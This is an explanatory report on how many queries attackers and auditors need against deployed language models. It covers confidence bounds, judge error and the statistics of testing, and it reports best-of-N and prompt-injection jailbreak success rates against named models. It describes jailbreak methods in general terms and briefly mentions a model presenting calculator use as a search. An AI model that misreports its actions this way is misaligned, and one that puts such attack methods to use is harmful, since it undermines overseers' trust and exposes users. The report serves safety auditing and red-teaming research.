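# Query budgets of attackers and auditors of deployed AI models

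## What is being bounded, and what each side needs

A query budget is the number of requests that a person or organisation can send to an AI model within the limits set by money, time or the provider's rules. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and generate a reply. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them as public services. Developers train these models to decline requests for dangerous help, and often add filters for the same purpose. These safeguards sometimes fail, and auditors and attackers both look for the failures, with opposite aims.

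An auditor may work for the developer, for a government institute or independently. The auditor wants to state, with a given level of confidence, that harmful responses are rarer than some rate, such as one in 100,000. An attacker wants one harmful response, or a method that keeps producing them. The auditor has to collect many responses and count every harmful one, while the attacker can ignore unsuccessful attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. An auditor of a large service may need to rule out chances many thousands of times smaller.

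### Queries, judges and clean results

A query here means one request to a model and the one response it returns. A prompt is only the text of the request, so sending the same prompt five times counts as five queries.

A judge, which is a person or model applying a stated scoring rule, then decides whether each response is harmful. One widely used judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 model fine-tuned for HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reprints its instructions. The judge reads the requested behaviour and the response, then answers yes or no. "Vague or very short instances do not count", and a response to a programming request should contain code. Other judges give graded scores. The judge for StrongREJECT, a similar collection, scores each response from 0 to 1 in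 steps of 0.25, and the researcher chooses the score at which a response counts as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would have counted at least as many responses as harmful.

A judge's mistakes matter more as harmful responses get rarer. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 100,000 as harmful, and the model's true rate of harmful responses is one in a million, the auditor will see about ten false alarms for each real failure. If the judge misses the harmful responses, the auditor records a clean result for a model that did respond harmfully.

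A clean result, meaning a test in which the judge found no harmful response, does not show that the rate of harmful responses is zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. The auditor can report an upper confidence bound, which is a value computed from the test data by a method that would give a figure above the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives an example in round numbers. With 100,000 sampled responses, a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An auditor who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.003%, or three in 100,000. The 95% accounts only for chance in sampling, not for errors by the judge or for prompts unlike the ones that matter.

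### What the harm probability depends on

The harm probability, written p, is the chance that one query, drawn from a stated distribution, gets a harmful response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the tester elicits responses, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure. In practice, a value of p applies to one combination of model, prompt distribution, sampling temperature and judge, and changing any of them can change p.

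A language model builds its response piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable piece, which researchers call greedy sampling. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Chance therefore affects both which prompt someone sends and which response the software draws for it.

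Many testers choose prompts carefully but pay little attention to how responses to the same prompt vary. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak wording added. With one greedy response per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the prompts harmfully. With 10,000 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these increases may be judge error, because a judge that grades 10,000 responses per prompt has 10,000 chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. The models were also tested without filters, so the percentages do not apply to a commercial service that has them. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model would refuse the same prompt every time over a thousand tries.

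Small changes in wording also matter. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings, not intended as attacks, of each of 309 prompts. For one prompt about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3 in ten million. For the most harmful rewording, it was 0.28, about two million times higher. The first figure comes from a statistical method for rare events and is too small to confirm by sampling 10,000 responses, but the second is easy to check by sampling.

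Reports that mix the two sources of chance are hard to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

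### Average, single-prompt and worst-case probability

The question "how likely is a harmful response?" can have three quite different answers, even when the model, temperature and judge are fixed. A hypothetical service with only three possible prompts illustrates this.

| Prompt | Share of ordinary use | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: a request for a recipe | 99.9% | 0 |
| B: a plain request for dangerous instructions | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
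| C: a disguised version of B that no ordinary user sends | 0% | 1 in 2 |

The same model has a different p depending on which prompts are considered. The average p over ordinary use weights each prompt's harm probability by its share of the traffic, which gives 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The p of one fixed prompt, here B, is one in 1,000. The worst p over all prompts an attacker could find is one in two.

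An auditor who replays a million ordinary queries should expect one harmful response, and could replay a billion without meeting prompt C. An attacker who repeats B needs 1,000 queries on average. One who already has C needs two, but most of that attacker's queries went into finding C, including those used on prompts that did not work. The average p can also change while the model stays the same. If C becomes public and grows to one query in 10,000, the average rises from one in a million to about 51 in a million.

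OpenAI has measured the average on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user turns uniformly at random from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. Another model judged the responses under fixed instructions, and after release the team compared the forecast rates with those in real traffic. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were much less accurate. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live service,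 so a model's surroundings also affect p.

The accuracy of these forecasts also depended on the distribution of prompts. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimate is still useful to an outsider without access to private logs, but it is an estimate of the average. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the company still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

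Researchers have several names for the p of a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability and use it to estimate a "worst-query risk", the highest p among n prompts drawn from some distribution. This is closer to what an attacker cares about than an average is, but an attacker does not have to sample prompts at random, and the paper's misuse tests covered only attackers who do not adapt.

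According to Kaur, a clean result on one set of prompts does not by itself set any upper limit on harm in another. All the harm could come from prompts that the test almost never includes but real users send constantly. To apply a bound from one set to the other, the auditor must assume something about how the two sets relate. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found the collections clearly unlike ordinary traffic. How much the collections differ from real attacks is unknown, because Kaur knew of no large public record of attack traffic to compare them with.

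### Small probabilities at large scale

If each query has a one-in-a-million probability, p, of producing a harmful response, a service that handles a billion queries a day should expect 1,000 harmful responses a day. This expected number is the number of queries times p, even if failures come in clusters. Jones and colleagues write that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while a typical test set has hundreds or thousands. ChatGPT alone has reached 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), so a billion queries a day would be less than one per user.

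The expected number of harmful responses differs from the chance of getting at least one. For n independent queries, each with probability p of a harmful response, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A service with a million queries a day and a p of one in a million averages one harmful response a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. At a billion queries a day with the same p, a day without a harmful response is practically impossible.

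The severity of 1,000 harmful responses a day depends on what the scoring rule counts as harmful. A provider might tolerate 1,000 insults, but even one response with usable instructions for a weapon could be too many if it reached the wrong person. In that case, the average p matters less than whether a determined person can get such a response on purpose.

### What the attacker works with

Most attackers of a commercial service have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal activations. Outside auditors often have the same access. Black-box access rules out some query-efficient methods, including the one Angell and colleagues use for rare events, which needs the weights.

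A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a response its safeguards are meant to prevent, like prompt C in the example. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries is good enough if each try uses little of the attacker's budget. A universal jailbreak is an attack strategy that works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can search for it once and then reuse it. An attacker therefore cares mainly about whether the budget is enough to find some prompt with a high enough p, and cares little about the true worst-case p.

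An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on earlier responses, keeping what seemed to help. The prompts therefore no longer come from a fixed distribution, and the formula for independent queries doesn't apply. Kaur concludes that when auditors hire an expert to attack a model this way, 100 queries, each shaped by the last, make up one trial, and a second trial requires someone to start again from scratch. Counting the queries as 100 trials would make a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

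Providers also monitor their traffic, and may limit an account's query rate or ban the account once its queries look suspicious. So an attacker can run out of accounts before running out of money, and an auditor can run out of money or reach the limit of what it has permission to do. How many queries does each side need, and how many can it send?

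## Statistical theory: how many clean queries support a bound

To show that p is below some limit, an auditor can first assume that p equals the limit. Each query would then avoid a harmful response with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries would all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor chooses n large enough to make that probability at most a small value δ, such as 5%. If none of the n queries produces a harmful response, either p is below the limit or the auditor got a result that had a probability of at most δ.

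Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ gives the number of clean queries:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on p | Clean queries at 95% | Clean queries at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
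| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 461 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more queries, while cutting the upper bound on p to a tenth takes ten times as many. If the auditor draws prompts at random from the distribution of interest, the bound on the average p holds even when a few prompts carry nearly all the risk.

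A model has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true p is half the limit, a test of the size in the 95% column will be clean only 22% of the time. If p is a tenth of the limit, the test will be clean 74% of the time. An auditor who runs the minimum number of queries will therefore fail many models that meet the target.

Estimating p takes far more queries than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that plain sampling takes about 10 million queries to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. A run of 300,000 queries with no failures is enough to say that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but not how far below.

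### What one or two failures cost

When the test finds harmful responses, the auditor can use the Clopper-Pearson method. After k harmful responses in n queries, the upper confidence bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer harmful responses is δ. With k = 0, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), the same as in the zero-failure rule. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, describes Clopper-Pearson as the method that earlier certifiers used on independently drawn prompts. The method works equally well for repeated responses to one prompt, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it that way at two temperatures.

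To keep the 95% bound at 1 in 100,000, an auditor who sees one harmful response needs about 474,000 queries in total, 58% more than the 300,000 needed with none. Two harmful responses raise the total to about 630,000, slightly more than double. Published intervals are often two-sided, which leaves only 2.5% for errors on the upper side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval after a clean result is about 3.7/n, so readers should check which kind of interval each audit uses before comparing them.

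### The auditor's queries for each attacker's query

Suppose that the auditor wants to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that an attacker's chance of at least one success in N independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is at most η. Then (1 − p)^N must be at least 1 − η, so −ln(1 − p) can be at most −ln(1 − η)/N. Putting that limit into the zero-failure rule gives

n = N × ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − η))

This ratio of clean queries to attacker queries is this report's own calculation from the two standard formulas, and it assumes that both sides draw their queries from the same distribution. With δ and η both at 5%, the auditor needs 58.4 clean queries for each query the attacker can make, or about 584,000 against an attacker with 10,000 tries.

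| Attacker's chance of success, at most | Auditor's queries per attacker query, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 28 | 44 |
| 5% | 58 | 90 |
| 1% | 298 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,603 |

The figure of 58 is easier to understand if the attacker's whole campaign of N queries counts as one trial. To show that such a campaign succeeds at most 5% of the time, the auditor has to run it from start to finish 59 times (58.4 rounded up) and see it fail every time. The same count holds for an adaptive attacker if the auditor uses that attacker's strategy in every run.

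N is the total number of tries by everyone the auditor is worried about. A thousand people with ten tries each have the same combined chance of success as one person with 10,000 tries, and they may be harder for a provider to notice.

For a real service, 58 to 1 probably understates the auditor's disadvantage, because attackers look for prompts on which the model does worse. If the attacker's prompts were 1,000 times as likely to produce harm as the auditor's prompts are on average, and the auditor somehow knew this, the ratio would be about 58,000 to 1. An auditor who doesn't know how much more likely the attacker's prompts are to produce harm can't calculate a ratio.

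### Bounding every prompt in a set

An average can hide one very bad prompt, so an auditor may want a separate limit for each prompt, such as 1 in 10,000 for each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times each. If the auditor computes a 95% bound for each prompt separately, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about 16 of the 313 could be wrong.

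The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted risk among the prompts. Each bound gets 0.05/313, or about 0.016%, so the chance that any of the 313 is too low is at most 5%, even if errors on different prompts tend to occur together. Each prompt needs ln(313/0.05)/p clean queries, about 87,400, and the whole set needs about 27 million. A bound on the average over the same set at the same limit needs 29,956 clean queries. Most of the difference comes from running a full test on every prompt. The correction itself multiplies the number of queries by only 2.9, because the number of prompts enters through a logarithm.

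An auditor who will make a claim only if all 313 prompts are clean can skip the correction. If some prompt exceeds the limit, that prompt has at most a 5% chance of a clean run, so the whole set also has at most a 5% chance. Skipping the correction lowers the total to about 9.4 million queries. But this is little help if some prompts fail, as they did for all five models in that experiment. The auditor then needs the correction to set bounds for the prompts that stayed clean, because the results determine which prompts those are. For each clean prompt, 10,000 responses support a joint 95% bound of about 1 in 1,140, which applies only to that prompt's exact wording.

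### What a fixed benchmark can certify

The rule of three gives some bound for any n, however weak. Kaur asks instead how far a clean result should change someone's mind about which of two rates is true. One is an elevated rate p, and the other is an acceptable rate r × p. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, because safety reports most often announce improvements of half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

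[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate. AdvBench, a public collection, has 520 prompts. For that many prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 a 44% chance after a clean result.

Reaching a lower ratio τ takes about ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)) clean queries. Kaur bases τ on how bad each wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs τ = 0.01. At r = 0.5, the regulator needs 915 clean queries if p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These are about twice the first table's numbers for 99% confidence, because telling p from half of p is harder than ruling p out.

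The same formula, solved for p, gives the lowest rate for which a benchmark of limited size can meet the standard. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. With that limit, the lowest rate is about 1 in 72,000, even for the weak standard of halving the odds. For any lower rate, Kaur proves that no clean result within the limit meets that standard, however varied the prompts. Under the regulator's standard of τ = 0.01, the lowest rate would be about 1 in 10,900.

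The proof is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 queries is an assumption about budgets. A developer that could run 10 million queries would lower the boundary a hundredfold. A judge that also counts borderline responses as harmful can put a category of harm above the boundary without extra queries, but the auditor would then be certifying a broader kind of failure.

Kaur also works out when one harmful response gives an auditor more evidence than a clean run, measuring evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two give equal evidence at a p of about 1 in 750, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. At 1 in 100,000, one harmful response gives about 266 times as much evidence as a clean run. At 1 in 100, the clean run gives 1.4 times as much. The elevated rate would then produce about five harmful responses in 520 queries, so seeing only one is a mild sign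 of safety. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it falls to about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

Public test suites are small by these standards. Kaur compared eight, the largest of which had 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to put p below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. If a model's true rate were 1 in 1,000, a run would still come back clean 73% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the largest suite. At 58 prompts per attacker try, a clean run on 2,100 prompts supports a bound for an attacker with about 36 tries, and a clean run on AdvBench supports one for an attacker with nine.

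Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A tester using AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting it.

The audit covers only the sizes of the suites, which do not all measure the same thing. The largest is a Chinese-language part of SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too readily. Developers could get far more than 2,100 responses from these suites by sampling each prompt many times, but the responses would no longer be independent draws from a wide range of requests.

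### Prompts that fail together

Test writers often build prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In one of Kaur's examples, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, 3,000 clean prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

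Kaur treats the design effect as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm probability drawn from a common distribution. With the same m and ρ, and rare failures, the penalty under that model is about 2.0, so the 3,000 prompts would count as roughly 1,480. With either method, the auditor has to know ρ, and a clean result contains no information about it because there are no failures to compare.

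A model's failures can be concentrated in a narrow set of inputs. Kim and colleagues generated large numbers of school mathematics problems from templates and looked at where small models went wrong. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. A test set without that value would have missed most of the failures, however many problems it contained. These were arithmetic mistakes, and harmful responses may cluster differently.

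Dependence can also come from the system itself. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies an assessor who suspects that one run of a program affects the next. It finds that a test with no failures can give less confidence than a test with a few. A long run of successes could mean that failures are rare, but it could also mean that successes come in long streaks and a streak of failures has not started yet. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. Separate requests to a language model usually share no memory, so this concern is weaker for single queries than for long conversations or agents that keep working in the same environment.

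### Judges that miss harmful responses

An auditor counts what the judge flags, and the judge flags a share of responses equal to

s × p + f × (1 − p)

where s is the share of harmful responses it catches and f is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. If f is zero, the auditor is in effect testing s × p, and the rule of three becomes 3/(s × p). A judge that catches 80% of harmful responses raises the cost of a 1-in-100,000 bound from 300,000 queries to 375,000. One that catches half doubles it.

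False alarms cause a different problem, because they make a clean result almost impossible. If f is 1 in 1,000, a test of 300,000 queries produces about 300 false alarms. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating s and f from a small set of human-labelled responses, then converting a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (s − f) × α on the flagged rate. They lower that limit to allow for error in the estimates. The procedure controls the risk of certifying an unsafe model, and it outperforms human labels alone if the judge is good enough. One of their comparisons used a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses.

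At the rates that matter for severe harm, the correction requires too many labels to be practical. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, s at 80% and f at 1 in 1,000, the auditor has to tell a flagged rate of 0.1008% from one of 0.1000%. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label more than 40 million harmless responses before even a model with no harmful responses had a 50% chance of passing. Having people read the 300 or so flagged responses and throw out the false alarms takes far less work.

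Reading the flagged responses does not reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. To measure s, the auditor needs responses already known to be harmful. If the judge catches all of 59 such responses, s is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The auditor then relies on two statements that each have a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 90%.

The value of s can also change between the sample and the audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis does not establish that length caused the drop, and recognising success is a different task from recognising harm. But an auditor who measured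 s on short responses and used that value for long ones could be wrong by a factor of four or more. More queries also will not reveal a kind of harmful response that the judge always misses.

### Stopping early and trying again

The rule of three assumes that the auditor decides the size of the test beforehand. Many auditors would rather check the results as they arrive and stop when they look conclusive. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that common confidence intervals are valid only for a fixed sample size. Ameur and colleagues simulated repeated checking in 200 runs of up to 3,000 episodes each, recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after every episode. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A "confidence sequence", a series of intervals built to stay valid however often someone looks, did so in 99.5%, but its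 intervals were wider on average at the end of the run.

An auditor can stop at the first failure and report that the test failed without raising the chance of wrongly passing a model, but extending the test after a failure does raise it. Suppose an auditor plans 300,000 queries, sees one harmful response, and extends the test to the 474,000 that the Clopper-Pearson method requires for one failure. If p is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of wrongly passing the model rises from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing a second extension, to 630,000, raises it to about 9.4%. Starting over raises it more, to about 40% for a developer that runs ten separate 300,000-query tests on such a model and publishes the first clean one.

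### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this statistical problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find bugs did not help much. For one program, the trend implied that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

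Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate. An observer who starts with no useful prior belief and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

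Their formula also gives another ratio of auditor queries to attacker queries. After n clean queries, the chance that the next N are also clean is about n/(n + N). Keeping the attacker's chance of success at 5% then takes 19 clean queries per attacker query, about a third of the earlier figure. The 58-to-1 ratio is higher because it guards against values of p near the top of the plausible range, while the 19-to-1 ratio averages over the whole range. The 19-to-1 ratio suits someone who wants a single best estimate of the attacker's chance, but a regulator who wants a guarantee would probably prefer the 58-to-1 ratio.

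Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it has not. If a developer patches a model after 200,000 queries and the auditor then runs 100,000 more without a failure, only those 100,000 count toward a bound for the patched model. Developers update commercial language models often, so a model may change before the auditor has run enough queries to support the bound.

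Time is less of an obstacle for language models than it was for flight software, because a provider can run many copies of the same model at once. Three billion queries, enough for a bound of one in a billion, is three days of traffic for a service that handles a billion a day. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing becomes feasible when a system can process inputs much faster in a test than in use. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very large tests practical, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. In an audit of a language model, the oracle is the judge. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They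 wrote that what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

### How far prior evidence lowers the number

An auditor who already has good reason to trust a system can use fewer tests. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. By the ordinary calculation, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car kills people no more often than human drivers do, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then supposed that the assessor was 90% confident, before any road test, that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver. Under the most pessimistic prior beliefs consistent with that confidence, the requirement fell to 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it rose to 476 million.

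For a limit of 1 in 100,000 harmful responses, the same formula gives about 75,000 clean queries for the confident auditor and 520,000 for the doubtful one, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. A strong prior belief therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of four. The reduction can be larger only if the auditor starts closer to 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, and an auditor who starts at 95% needs no queries.

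The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues had in mind cars with simple safety systems that engineers can check separately from the machine learning. Language models have filters, but these are often machine-learning systems too. A developer's record could also support the figure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier models that all met the target would give 90%. But someone would have to know that all eight had met it, and the ninth would have to be similar enough to them for their record to count.

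## Repeated-sampling experiments: how attack success grows with attempts

The formulas for clean queries treat p as a single number, but a model's p differs from one harmful request to the next. To measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker, researchers send each request many times and calculate the share of requests that produce at least one harmful response within N tries. This share is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N. "ASR" alone usually means ASR@1, with one attempt per request, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

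### Random variations of a request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced best-of-N sampling as an attack on commercial models. The software sends a random variation of a harmful request, passes the response to a judge, and repeats until the judge finds a harmful response or the N tries run out. The variations stay readable, and no try depends on earlier responses. The team tested 159 HarmBench requests at temperature 1, with up to 10,000 tries each. GPT-4o was the judge, and people reviewed every response it flagged.

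Sent once and unaltered, the requests got a harmful response 0.6% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one request in 159) and never from Gemini 1.5 Pro. With random variations, the success rates were much higher:

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
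| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

Hughes and colleagues estimated the figures for 100 and 1,000 tries from a single run of each request, by shuffling the order of its tries 100 times and averaging the results. Each run stopped at its first success, so the success was always the last try and shuffling could only move it earlier. The figures in the two left-hand columns are therefore somewhat higher than the original order would give.

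The attack was cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost on GPT-4o at about $9 for N = 100 and $866 for N = 10,000, including the judge. These figures are proportional to N, but requests drop out once they succeed, so early attempts cover more requests than later ones. A run of N = 100 would therefore probably cost more than $9, though still little.

To describe the growth, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

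−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

−log(ASR) approaches zero as the success rate nears 100%. The constant a is its value at one try, so a higher a means a more resistant model, and b sets how fast that resistance falls with more tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fitting the curve to the first and last columns of the table gives an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28, using natural logarithms. This curve predicts a success rate of 62.5% at 1,000 tries, close to the 62.7% in the table. With this b, each tenfold increase in N cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. Hughes and colleagues found similar values of b for many models, while a varied widely.

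This growth is much slower than the formula for a single p would give. If all 159 requests had the same p, a success rate of 41.2% after 100 tries would rise to 99.5% after 1,000. The real curve flattens because some requests are far harder than others.

The attack also worked with images and speech, with up to 7,200 tries per request. For images, success ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. For speech, it ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3. The attack succeeded less often with images than with text on GPT-4o (56% versus 87%), but about 10 points more often with speech than with text on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An auditor who tests only text therefore can't assume the result holds for other kinds of input.

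Text inputs that had worked once usually failed when sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text input another 100 times and got harmful responses about 30% of the time on average. At that rate, an attacker would need only three or four tries, on average, to get another harmful response from the same input.

Some defences lower attack success at every number of attempts. Attacks succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, compared with 94% against an ordinary Llama 8B model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect from a newer training method. At 7,200 attempts, the method cut success from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B, both small, old models.

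### Measurements on 2025 and 2026 models

The commercial models in the table all date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. Later tests used different attacks and judges, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the gain from repeated attempts against Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, depended on the attack method. One method succeeded on 11.9% of requests with a single attempt and on 44% with the maximum number of attempts the test allowed. Three other methods succeeded on 5% or less even with the maximum.

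*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates per attempt for two 2026 models. The researchers made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with one family of fixed attacks, and counted a response as harmful if at least four of five judges agreed. They confirmed 80 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts, or about one in 600) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%, or about one in 2,900). The ASR@N would be higher if these successes were spread over many requests than if they came from a few. A different type of attack, which used a single persuasive message and no search, succeeded far more often, on 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5.

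Most of the newer figures on attack success by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The curve flattens, as it did for the 2024 models.

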